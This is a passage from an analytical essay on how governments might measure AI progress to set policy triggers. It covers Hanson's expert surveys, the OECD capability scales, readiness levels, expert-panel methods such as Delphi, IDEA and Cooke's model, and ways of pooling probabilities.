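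The growth formula can also test whether acceleration explains the gap between newcomers and veterans. In the field just described, with 25 years to go, a veteran of 20 years would correctly answer 5% and a newcomer of five years would correctly answer 2.5%. Putting those answers into the simple formula gives 380 and 195 years, a ratio of about two. Faster growth increases this ratio, but never beyond four, because the veteran has only four times the newcomer's experience. In the survey, the median for the most experienced group was about five times that for the least experienced, counting from 2016, when people answered.

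Acceleration probably explains some of the difference between the groups. It could explain all of it only if the groups were further apart in experience than twenty years versus five, and nearly all the progress had come very recently. AI Impacts suggested that newer researchers may also overestimate the significance of progress. Eight veterans are too few to settle the question, and they may have worked in slower areas.

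### The dispute over the unit of distance

Hanson defended his method in an interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He called it an outside view, meaning a forecast based on past rates of progress instead of a theory of what will happen next. He argued that people who think about something in the abstract become confident in simple stories and neglect the details. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a hard problem knows which obstacles remain, so a question about that problem should get a more careful answer than a question about AI in general.

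He also thought innovation consists mostly of small improvements, with an occasional larger one. If AI is like that, the average pace over the past twenty years is a reasonable guide to the next twenty, and a field far from its goal is unlikely to reach it suddenly. But he considered past experience relevant only while researchers keep working with similar tools, problems and incentives.

Critics object that distance in a research field has no natural unit. Suppose, for example, that time horizons rise from one minute to one hour in five years, and that human level means 1,000 hours. The field has then covered about 0.1% of the distance in hours, and the simple formula gives another 5,000 years. If distance is counted in doublings instead, the field has completed about six of the sixteen it needs, or 37%, and the formula gives eight and a half years. Both calculations describe the same system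 and assume a constant pace. An expert who answers "5%" does not say which unit they are using, and may not know.

Someone who measures progress in hours will give very low ratings until shortly before the end. Those ratings may be reasonable, since most of the visible improvement may come late, but it is a mistake to extrapolate them in a straight line. Counting doublings can also mislead, because some doublings are harder to achieve than others.

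Computing power raises a related problem. Suppose the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold over the twenty years in which they covered 5% of the distance. Continuing "at the same pace" for 372 years would then multiply it by a further $10^{56}$ or so, and it is hard to believe that matching a human brain would require that much. Hanson's defenders could answer that progress is limited by ideas, not computers, so the extra computing power would make little difference. That was easier to argue in 2012 than after the much larger training runs of 2020 onwards.

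I think the main question is whether the conditions that produced the ratings still hold. If they do, the veterans' experience counts for a lot.

### Old ratings and the systems of 2026

Language is the clearest case against extrapolating the old ratings. At a constant pace, Cardie's rating of 20% would have put human-level language processing in 2093, and Kautz's 10% would have put it in 2196. By 2026, language models often handled language as well as a competent person or better. They still made mistakes that people would not, but few researchers would say that most of the distance from 1993 to human level remained.

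If the pace doubles every six years, Cardie's answer gives 2026. The match is weak evidence, because nobody chose a growth rate in advance and doubling every twelve years gives 2036. Kautz's answer gives 2035 even with six-year doubling.

Mitchell's estimate of 5% for analogical reasoning implied that AI would reach human level in about 2392. Researchers in her field often used puzzles in which one string of letters changes into another and the solver has to change a third string in the same way. Language models now solve many such puzzles. Their performance on puzzles unlike any in their training is more disputed, so it is harder to say that they have mastered analogical reasoning than that they have mastered translation. Even so, after fourteen years, the forecast of nearly four centuries looks badly wrong.

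Robotic grasping has gone differently. Dollar estimated that the field had covered less than 1% of the distance, though he noticed progress accelerating. His rating implied a timeline of about two thousand years, which isn't credible, but he was right that the field had a long way to go. Robot hands still seem clumsy beside human ones in unfamiliar surroundings.

These three cases suggest that the experts were better at ranking the subfields by progress than at estimating how far each had come. Language had the highest rating and advanced furthest, while grasping had the lowest and still lags. Wendy Hall's answer fits this pattern less well. She told Hanson in 2013 that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years, yet many people now use language models as tutors. Whether those models match a good human teacher depends on what Hall meant by human level, the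 same problem that Faltings and Rossi had with constraints.

A defender of the method can fairly reply that developers found a new and faster way of making progress when they began training very large models, and that Hanson had made an exception for exactly this. But planners most need advance warning of such a change, and they can't get it from a formula that works only until the change happens.

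### What the question can still be used for

The fraction question takes little effort to ask, and experts can answer it without training. It is most useful when organisers ask the same people repeatedly and keep both ends of the scale fixed. Suppose an expert says that AI has come 5% of the way to a goal over the past twenty years, and two years later says 8%, measured from the same starting date to the same goal. The average pace has risen sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5 percentage points a year. That increase is worth investigating even if nobody can say what a percentage point means.

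Experts may shift their idea of human level as systems improve, so the organisers should also ask them to rate the earlier state again. If an expert who first rated it at 5% now rates it at 3%, part of the scale has moved.

The question is also a good way to begin an interview. An expert who answers 5% can then describe the remaining 95%, and the obstacles they mention may belong on the list of sub-problems. This draws on the veteran's knowledge of what has resisted solution, which is the strongest part of Hanson's defence, without using it to forecast a date.

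A fraction is much weaker as the condition for a trigger. Suppose experts agree that AI has come halfway to choosing experiments as well as a competent doctoral student, all of it in the last four years. At a constant pace, the other half will take four more years, which is enough time for the government that needs a little over two years to fund and train its inspectors. If the pace has been doubling every year and keeps doubling, the other half will take less than one year, and the inspectors will be more than a year late. The rating is 50% in both cases. The treasury also couldn't easily check that AI had reached 50%, because no expert has had to say what a system at 50% can do that a system at 40% cannot.

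## Rating against described levels

The government that needs inspectors can make a halfway rating easier to check by replacing the percentage with written levels. Experts who answer 30% and 60% may have the same opinion of the system and never find out. For choosing experiments, the first level might be a system that finds the best settings within a range a researcher has fixed. At the second level, the system proposes its own experiments, but a supervisor would reject most of them. At the third, the supervisor would accept most of them, as they would from a competent doctoral student. Experts then choose the level that fits. When two experts disagree, each can point to the phrase they think the system fails to satisfy, and someone can look for evidence on it.

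A written level also stays the same across rounds of ratings, although experts may become stricter about what they call "competent".

But levels are coarse. A system could improve for two years within the second level without any change in its rating, which is a problem for a planner who needs early notice. The steps may also be unequal, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate of progress or the years remaining. That is a small loss, given how those calculations turned out for Hanson's respondents. A more serious difficulty is that whoever writes a level has to decide which improvements belong together, and AI may not achieve those improvements at the same time.

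### From test questions to levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has written level descriptions for nine abilities. It first tried a more concrete approach in a 2016 pilot, asking computer scientists whether AI could answer each of the 113 questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of abilities such as literacy and numeracy.

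Baret, Révai and colleagues report that the pilot and its follow-up relied on a core panel of 10 to 15 experts. In 2016 the panel spent two days discussing the questions and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The experts were to imagine a team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 and 2022, and also tried it with PISA questions and with tasks from particular occupations.

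The experts disagreed about whether AI could answer the test questions, even though there was little doubt about the right answers. Some considered only whether a system could answer that set of questions, while others took the questions as samples of a broad ability and judged whether AI had it. Specialists in language did not always know what the latest vision systems could do. The OECD rewrote its instructions, added sample questions and told the experts to imagine a single system for the whole test. Agreement rose between 2016 and the later rounds on the literacy questions but not on numeracy, and none of the studies produced an overall consensus.

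In 2021 the experts' ratings on numeracy diverged, but their written reasons and discussion showed broadly the same view of what AI could do. This is a good argument for described levels, since the experts could agree on a description when they couldn't agree on a yes or no. It is not conclusive, because people in a meeting can accept wording that each understands differently.

Another drawback of the test questions was the expense of surveying experts. For one study of PISA science questions, the OECD contacted about 170 experienced researchers, and 18 completed the survey. Baret and colleagues concluded that repeating such a survey every few years would be very difficult, and expensive even with a small panel. They had also noticed that the experts kept citing benchmarks and competitions to justify their answers. The OECD therefore decided to use benchmark and competition results directly,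 and to rely on expert judgement where no suitable test existed.

### Nine abilities, five levels

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 as a trial version, after five years of work. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 on each scale covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The project also drafted a scale for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the trial version.

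The next table gives the ratings from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which describe the best systems of November 2024. The last column summarises what the experts thought those systems still lacked.

| Ability | Level | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Sound analytical reasoning, and learning while in use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Inferring what other people intend |
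| Problem solving | 2 | Reliable work on problems stated in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | Assessing its own work and adapting it to a changing field |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Evaluating its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handling varied objects in cluttered, changing surroundings |
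| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Multi-step tasks and reliable work with people |

The rating for metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, is less settled than it appears in the table. The OECD put GPT-4 and similar models at levels 2 to 3 in its detailed account of the scales.

No single system had all these ratings. The experts gave creativity a 3 because of AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, but rated language models at 2. The rating for problem solving came from symbolic programs that plan deliveries or check designs for errors. A planner who read the table as describing one system would overestimate what that system could do.

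Every rating is a 2 or a 3 because the lower levels were defined by what AI had already achieved and the upper ones by what remained, which put the systems of the day near the middle. The OECD acknowledged this. So although vision and creativity have the same rating, AI may not be equally close to human ability in both.

### How robust is robust enough?

A system earns a level only if it performs robustly, so one impressive demonstration is not enough. In its overview, the OECD requires a system to "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the level, but in its chapter on method it describes AI at a given level as able to reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level.

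Whether a level requires most dimensions or all of them can change a rating. The language scale has six dimensions: command of meaning, forms of input and output, number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. Suppose a system is at level 4 in three of them, at level 3 in a fourth, and at level 2 in reasoning and learning. It rates 3 if most dimensions are enough, but 2 if all are required. The experts put language models at level 3 even though they thought weak reasoning, invented facts and an inability to keep learning held the models back, so they used the more lenient version.

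A trigger would produce more false alarms under the lenient rule and more misses under the strict one. The lenient rule can also hide the level reached on the one aspect that matters. A government worried about AI research would care far more about reasoning than about the number of languages, and in this example it could learn nothing about reasoning from the rating of 3.

The evidence behind the ratings varies greatly. The vision rating used a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were rated level 2, three level 4 and none level 5. The vision rating also covered 32 component abilities, rated from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and the answers of ChatGPT 4o. For manipulation, 11 benchmark tasks were found, but none covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. Creativity had no comprehensive test, so its rating was based on examples. The robotics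 rating combined published work with interviews and workshops. In general the OECD had tests for the middle levels and relied on expert estimates for the higher ones. AI has yet to reach those higher levels, so a trigger set there would depend on judgement even though the scale as a whole draws on tests.

### One scale, level by level

The problem-solving scale is the most relevant to automated research. The staffing of a hospital ward can illustrate its levels.

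At level 1 a system receives the problem in an exact form, such as equations or logical constraints. For example, it produces a rota from a list of nurses, their shifts and the rules on rest.

At level 2, the problem is stated in a profession's ordinary terms, and the system combines numbers with reasoning about time, space and how a situation might develop. For example, it could work out what happens to the rota if influenza fills the beds and nurses begin to fall ill.

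Level 3 covers problems that people describe in everyday words. The head nurse could write that night shifts keep going wrong because two colleagues don't get on. The system would have to turn this into a structured problem and reason about what each colleague wants and believes.

At level 4 the system observes the ward, notices without being told that something is wrong, and develops an approach. It learns from its earlier attempts, builds rapport with the staff and can handle some professional problems in fields such as medicine and law.

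Level 5 covers problems that span several fields and affect one another. The trouble on the ward might involve bullying, employment law and patient safety, and the system would have to resolve it while keeping the trust of everyone involved.

In late 2024 the experts found that language models could accept problems in everyday words, which belongs to level 3, but were brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could solve. By late 2026, models that prove new theorems would surely earn more than a 1. Level 4 would be harder to judge, because experts would have to decide whether keeping notes counts as learning from experience, as with flexible memory on Cremer and Whittlestone's map. The OECD also put professional skill and learning in the same level, and developers have improved professional skill much faster than learning.

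The description of level 5 also includes the remark that the ability is "beyond current technological limits". This is a claim about the state of AI at the time of writing, which doesn't belong in the definition of a level. If a system reached level 5, the OECD would have to change the text even though the ability it describes would be the same.

### Old ratings and the planned update

The ratings were about seven months old when they were published. The experts had considered an early version of OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. OECD's *From PISA to AI* left o1's successor, o3, and the Chinese model R1 to the next edition. If time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated, they more than triple in seven. Anyone who treats the table as current in December 2026 is relying on ratings more than two years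 old.

The OECD planned to make the first update at the beginning of 2026 and to launch a panel of experts modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago. The experts would answer monthly questions about what AI can do. The OECD also planned to ask groups of experts to study research plans and identify abilities where a breakthrough might be near. Such a study could be more useful to a planner than the ratings, because the ratings describe only what AI can already do.

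OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* named two priorities for 2026: keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to jobs. For the second, the project planned to present its first findings on occupations at an April session, *AI's Implications for work* (2026), and the OECD (2026) published an index that combines the gaps between AI's levels and a job's requirements. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs had the smallest gap.

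In June 2026 the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented this index as new but did not mention revised ratings, a monthly panel or a study of breakthroughs. The OECD may have published them elsewhere or later, so it is unclear what happened to the update. Unless the OECD rated AI again before building the index, the index compares today's jobs with the AI of November 2024, although it is meant to help people think five to ten years ahead.

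### Technology readiness levels

The OECD's scales describe what AI can do. An older scale, the technology readiness level, has nine steps that describe where a technology has been shown to work. NASA introduced it, and the European Commission and defence agencies later adopted it for funding and purchasing decisions.

| Setting | Steps |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1: basic principles observed; 2: application proposed; 3: concept proved by experiment; 4: technology validated in the laboratory |
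| Relevant or simulated environment | 5: technology validated there; 6: technology demonstrated there |
| Real operation | 7: prototype demonstrated; 8: system complete and qualified; 9: system proven in use |

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, built their own scale for AI on the same progression. They preferred the setting to reported performance because a reader can usually find the setting in a description of the work, and because a good benchmark score doesn't mean a system is ready for use. Raters also don't need to decide what human level means, a decision that caused much trouble in rating the fraction of distance.

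Unlike a rocket valve, which has one job, an AI technology may have to do many different things. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) adapted the nine levels to AI and added a second dimension, generality, meaning the breadth of what the technology has to do. It charted each technology's readiness as generality increased, and found that narrow versions could reach the highest levels while more general ones remained far below. A 2022 edition by Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues rated the original technologies again and added new ones.

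A cleaning robot shows why the second dimension is necessary. The ratings here are illustrative. If the job is to vacuum the floor of an ordinary home, the robot is at level 9, because people have bought and relied on such machines for more than twenty years. If the job is to clean any home as well as a hired cleaner, the robot has to pick clothes off the floor, unload the dishwasher, scrub the bath and tell rubbish from a child's drawing, all in a house it has never seen. In late 2024 laboratories could demonstrate some of these chores separately, which suggests level 3 or 4. On the OECD's manipulation scale, unloading a dishwasher belongs to level 4, two levels above the best robots of the time.

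Vasquez and colleagues rate a system as only as ready as its least ready essential part, so the vacuum cleaner's success doesn't raise the rating of the general robot. They also rate each project at the breadth it claims for itself, so a team that says its robot cleans homes but has tested it only on floors gets the lower rating for cleaning homes.

The inspectors' trigger also needs to specify how broad a task it covers. Programs that choose the settings for the next training run have been in routine use for years, so "choosing experiments" in that narrow sense is at level 9. Choosing the next experiment in an open-ended research project is much less mature. If the government set its trigger at level 7 without specifying the breadth, one expert could say that AI had met the condition long ago and another that AI was still far from meeting it.

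### Can readiness go down?

An AI system that has passed its tests can fail as soon as its inputs differ from its training data, even if nobody has changed it, whereas a bridge that has passed its tests usually stays fit for use until it wears out. For this reason Vasquez and colleagues reserve their top level for systems whose operators monitor them for changes in the inputs and have a process for retraining them. They also describe an earlier scale for machine learning, by Lavin and colleagues, in which a project can move back to a lower level.

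Some critics want a larger change. Vasquez and colleagues summarise interviews by Browne and colleagues in which defence experts called the NASA scale ineffective for AI. Browne's group then proposed minimum standards for areas such as data and governance, and some commercial products at level 9 on the NASA scale rated level 1 on theirs. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes also rating the people who use a system, including whether they know its limits and how it fails.

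These additions make sense for an army deciding whether to depend on a system, but they could mislead a government guarding against one. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success, and won't wait for trained operators or good governance. A system that helps with an attack in one attempt out of twenty would fail the OECD's test of robustness and get a low readiness level, yet it might already be dangerous. A trigger for misuse should therefore probably fire well below the level at which a careful customer would buy the system.

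### Levels written around yesterday's systems

The OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory follows the history of computing. Level 1 describes databases, level 2 web search and level 3 models trained on massive datasets, such as language models. Level 3 on the language scale includes fine-tuning, a way developers improve a model after its main training, but knowing that a model was fine-tuned doesn't help much in judging how well it uses language. A new kind of system might write better than any before it and still not fit the description. Experts would then have to ignore part of the description or give a rating they didn't believe.

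The scales also differ on the order in which AI would overcome its faults. Language models sometimes state invented facts, which is known as hallucination. The knowledge scale places solving this problem at level 5, and the language scale places critical thinking there too, but the metacognition scale places the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. One advance could therefore satisfy part of level 3 on one scale and part of level 5 on two others. The OECD noticed the inconsistency and said later versions might need to remove it.

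One remedy is to describe how demanding a task is without mentioning any AI system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 written rubrics to rate the demands of individual test questions. It applies them to 63 tasks and 15 language models, and predicts well whether a model will succeed on a new question. The OECD's metacognition scale is similar. Its level 3 example is a robot that meets an unfamiliar door handle and has to find out how it works, and this example will be as clear in ten years as it is now. But someone still has to decide which demands a dangerous project would make, and for long research projects that may be as hard as writing the levels.

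### What the top level hides

A scale that ends at human level gives every system above that level the same rating. The choice of human also matters, and the OECD admitted that some of its scales use an average person and others an expert. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators. Nearly all professional writers fall between the two, so a system could go from writing a decent wedding speech to writing publishable novels and still be rated level 4.

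Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) divides this range more finely, into emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and ties the levels to percentiles of human performance. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) found that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. The OECD also objected that "outperforms 100% of humans", DeepMind's condition for the top level, is abstract and hard to measure. Many kinds of research work have no ranking of people from which to calculate a percentile.

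The readiness scale has a similar problem at the top, where a product with a hundred users and one with a hundred million can both be at level 9. The OECD has said it may extend its scales to abilities that people lack, rather than to doing human work faster or more accurately. Speed and the number of copies may matter just as much to the inspectors, so the government may have to add a level that specifies both.

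## Choosing the experts and combining their answers

Once the government has written its levels, it has to pick the twenty experts who will apply them. A panel of robotics professors and a panel of AI company staff could read the same description of level 3 and disagree about whether any system meets it, and the money for training inspectors depends on the answer. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for choosing experts, questioning them and combining their answers. It makes the result depend less on which experts take part and who talks most.

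### Who counts as an expert

Specialists in a sub-problem know which results are solid and which came from a favourable test, and a panel needs that knowledge to rate progress against described levels. But they know less about neighbouring fields, and Baret and colleagues suspected that this had lowered some ratings in the OECD's trials. A specialist whose grants depend on a problem being unsolved also has a reason, perhaps unconscious, to judge it unsolved.

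Generalists, such as people who evaluate AI models or study the economics of AI, are more likely to notice when an advance in one field solves a problem in another. But much of what they know is second-hand, so their ratings may just reflect published benchmarks and company announcements.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has run a panel of experts known as LEAP since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. The 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and specialists in AI policy. Every month they answer forecasting questions and explain their reasoning, and they earn more if their forecasts are accurate. The organisers decided in advance which groups to invite, such as the most-cited AI researchers, and weighted the answers so that the people who replied resembled those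 on the original list. The weighting did not change the main conclusions.

Members of the four professions gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. So the mix of professions may matter less than one would expect, at least for broad questions about AI's future. Rating a single sub-problem takes more technical knowledge, so an expert's speciality may matter more there.

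LEAP also includes about 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. Superforecasters are good at using past frequencies and putting probabilities on their beliefs. But few of them could tell a sound machine learning experiment from one that only looks sound, and past frequencies are a poor guide when a field speeds up. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute found them about as accurate overall as specialists, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that top forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. A planner would do better to ask them how likely a rating is to change by next year than to ask for the rating itself.

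Staff of AI companies may use a model months before outsiders hear of it, so a panel without them could be rating outdated systems. Their interests can bias their ratings upward, because company shares are worth more if AI looks powerful, or downward, because a high rating could bring regulation. They are also hard to recruit. Baret and colleagues found that researchers in industry often felt uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy, and only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies. The government could let company staff submit anonymous ratings without evidence, and publish those ratings separately. If company staff suddenly began to rate a sub-problem two levels above everyone else, that would be worth investigating, though outsiders couldn't check the reason.

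By late 2026 a panel could also include AI systems. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* placed several systems level with superforecasters on general forecasting questions, although the institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. On 1 December, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of ten AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. An AI system can cheaply give a rating every day. But the government would then be relying on AI to judge whether AI had become capable enough to need inspectors, so it is safer to use these ratings as a check on the human panel than to count them towards the trigger.

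Good experts are hard to keep. The OECD randomly divided 44 experienced computer scientists into groups of 11 and offered each group different terms for completing its survey. More than half of those offered €800 finished it, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report. The groups were tiny, but a government that needs ratings every six months should probably budget to pay its experts. It should also decide in advance how to replace members who leave, because stricter replacements could make AI appear to have gone backwards.

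### Questioning the panel

Organisers can have the experts discuss a question until they agree, or keep them apart and average their answers. In a discussion, experts can share evidence and correct misunderstandings, but one confident expert may sway the rest, and groups often end up more extreme or more certain than their members were beforehand. Experts who answer separately avoid these pressures but can't learn from one another.

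The Delphi method is designed to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts may then revise their own. This process can be repeated until the answers settle. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without repercussions.

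For its trials, the OECD replaced this method's written feedback between rounds with a three-hour online meeting. The experts liked exchanging references, and many explained during the meeting how they would now change their ratings. The OECD then invited them to update their ratings in the survey, but none did. The recorded ratings therefore included opinions that some experts no longer held. An organiser can avoid this by collecting the second set of ratings before the meeting ends.

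*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, criticises Delphi for removing uncertainty by forcing experts to agree. That is a danger if the rounds continue until everyone has moved to the middle, since some experts will move only to finish the exercise. But a facilitator can stop after two rounds and report any remaining spread in their answers.

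In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then discuss their answers with a facilitator, mainly to share evidence and make sure they understand the question in the same way. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organisers combine these mathematically rather than seeking agreement.

Suppose one of the government's experts puts AI at level 2 for choosing experiments, because every proposal she has seen came from a model released a year ago. In the discussion, a colleague describes a recent trial in which a supervisor accepted most of a newer model's proposals, and she moves to level 3. Another expert hears the same account, thinks the supervisor was lenient, and stays at level 2. Both experts now know about the trial, and their ratings differ because they judge it differently.

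### Weighting experts by their results

Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal test question is one whose answer is unknown when the experts reply but becomes known later. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that organisers can also use results they know and the experts don't. To do well, experts have to give ranges that contain the answer about as often as they claim.

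An expert typically gives three values for each question: one that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $N$ test questions, the organisers calculate the share of true answers, $s_i$, that fell in each interval. The score for statistical accuracy is

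$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, $C$ is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, on foodborne disease, gives this as one of the model's two scores. The other is informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges:

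$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of the plausible range in interval $i$, and the organisers average $I$ over the questions. An expert who says that a score will be between 0 and 100 is accurate but tells a planner nothing.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked people to predict the best AI score at the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of professional hacking tasks. The best score was 35% at the time of the survey and 82% at the end of the year. Suppose Maria had given 40, 60 and 85 as her three values, and Tom 50, 55 and 60. With 0 to 100 as the plausible range, Maria's informativeness is 0.47 and Tom's is 1.76, but only Maria's range contains the answer.

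Suppose they give similar ranges for nine more questions. Of the ten correct answers, one falls below Maria's range, four between her lowest value and her median, four between her median and her highest value, and one above her range. Her accuracy score is 0.83. For Tom, two fall between his lowest value and his median, three between his median and his highest value, and five above his range. His accuracy score is 0.0006.

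The model multiplies the two scores, so Maria gets 0.39 and Tom about 0.001, and her opinion counts roughly 370 times as much as his. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, which defends a survey on sea-level rise, explains that the model also gives no weight to experts below a minimum accuracy, so Tom's opinion may not count at all. Informativeness matters mainly in choosing between accurate experts.

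Benchmarks provide plenty of questions for testing experts' predictions about AI. They can also expose carelessness. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, some people predicted a score on a set of machine learning tasks that was higher than the tasks seemed to allow. But predicting a benchmark score is a different skill from judging whether AI can choose experiments well. The government could test that judgment more directly by having a model propose fifty experiments and asking a researcher outside the panel which ones she would run. Before she answers, each panel member would give a range for the number she will accept. METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations could have supplied a similar question if METR had asked experts beforehand how many designs its staff would find useful.

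The accuracy score treats the ten AI questions as independent, but AI benchmarks tend to rise together. If a new training method raises all the benchmark scores in one year, a sensible expert could miss five answers for a single reason and lose nearly all their weight. The government would need questions from several years and several sub-problems to separate poor judgement from one surprise. The choice of accuracy measure also matters. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies that used Cooke's model, and found that they behaved differently.

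Selecting good forecasters can help. In Wilson's results, the ten-bot team finished a quarter of a point per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. Bots presumably vary in quality much more than senior researchers do, so weighting a human panel would probably help less. Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that weighting may alienate the experts. For a panel of twenty busy people, equal weights after an IDEA discussion are a sensible start. The organisers can still include a few test questions in each round and use the scores once they have enough of them.

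### How the wording changes the answer

Careful selection is wasted if the experts answer a different question from the one the planner had in mind. The best-known example is a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when all occupations could be fully automated. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the first question and by 2116 for the second.

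An occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than machines that are better at every task. Yet respondents' answers put it 69 years later. The question about occupations first had respondents think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. There is no obvious way to tell which date better represents what the researchers believed.

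Even the form of the answer can change people's estimates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked some researchers for the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Those asked for a year gave timelines 57% shorter. In another survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

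The background figures given with a question can also shift answers. LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and gave 2% as the starting level. A later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4%. An expert who expected a ninefold increase would have answered 18% using the old figure and about 37% using the new one.

### What LEAP asked and what it reported

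In its most quoted question, LEAP described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at the end of that year. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which is a predicted share of votes. Murphy and colleagues first reported it as the chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

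An invented respondent shows how far apart the two can be. She thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her average prediction for the share is

$$0.2 \times 85\% + 0.8 \times 15\% = 29\%$$

although her probability of rapid progress is 20%. Another respondent might be certain that progress won't be rapid, but think that 29% of the panel are incurable enthusiasts. He would give the same answer.

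When critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. That made the sentence accurate, but the experts' own probabilities were still unknown. At least one respondent admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since it came with several pages of scenarios.

LEAP's researchers had a good reason for asking about votes. In 2030 people may still argue about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers will be able to count the panel's votes and pay the people who predicted them well. The critics suggested asking for both the respondent's own probability and a prediction about the panel, which would have added one question and prevented the confusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP asked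 a clearer question about a different event in spring 2026. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. The organisers can score the answers to that question.

This form would suit the government because its trigger depends on a panel's ratings. The government could ask how likely the median expert's rating is to reach level 3 within two years, and use the answer to plan its budget. It would have to ask separately whether AI will actually reach level 3.

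The scenarios caused another dispute. One critic thought even the slow scenario described so much progress that it was very unlikely by 2030, while some panel members who had read the same detailed description thought AI had already reached it. The government should therefore test its levels on a few experts before the first round by asking them to explain, in their own words, what each level requires.

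### Three ways to combine probabilities

Suppose three experts give a 10%, 30% and 80% chance that AI will reach level 3 within two years. The mean is 40% and the median is 30%. A third method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The pooled probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

which is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Their odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 4. The product is about 0.19 and its cube root about 0.575, so the pooled probability is $0.575/1.575$, or about 37%.

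The three methods differ more when one expert is nearly certain. The last column shows the results if the most confident expert says 99% instead of 80%.

| Method | 10%, 30%, 80% | 10%, 30%, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 46% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 37% | 63% |

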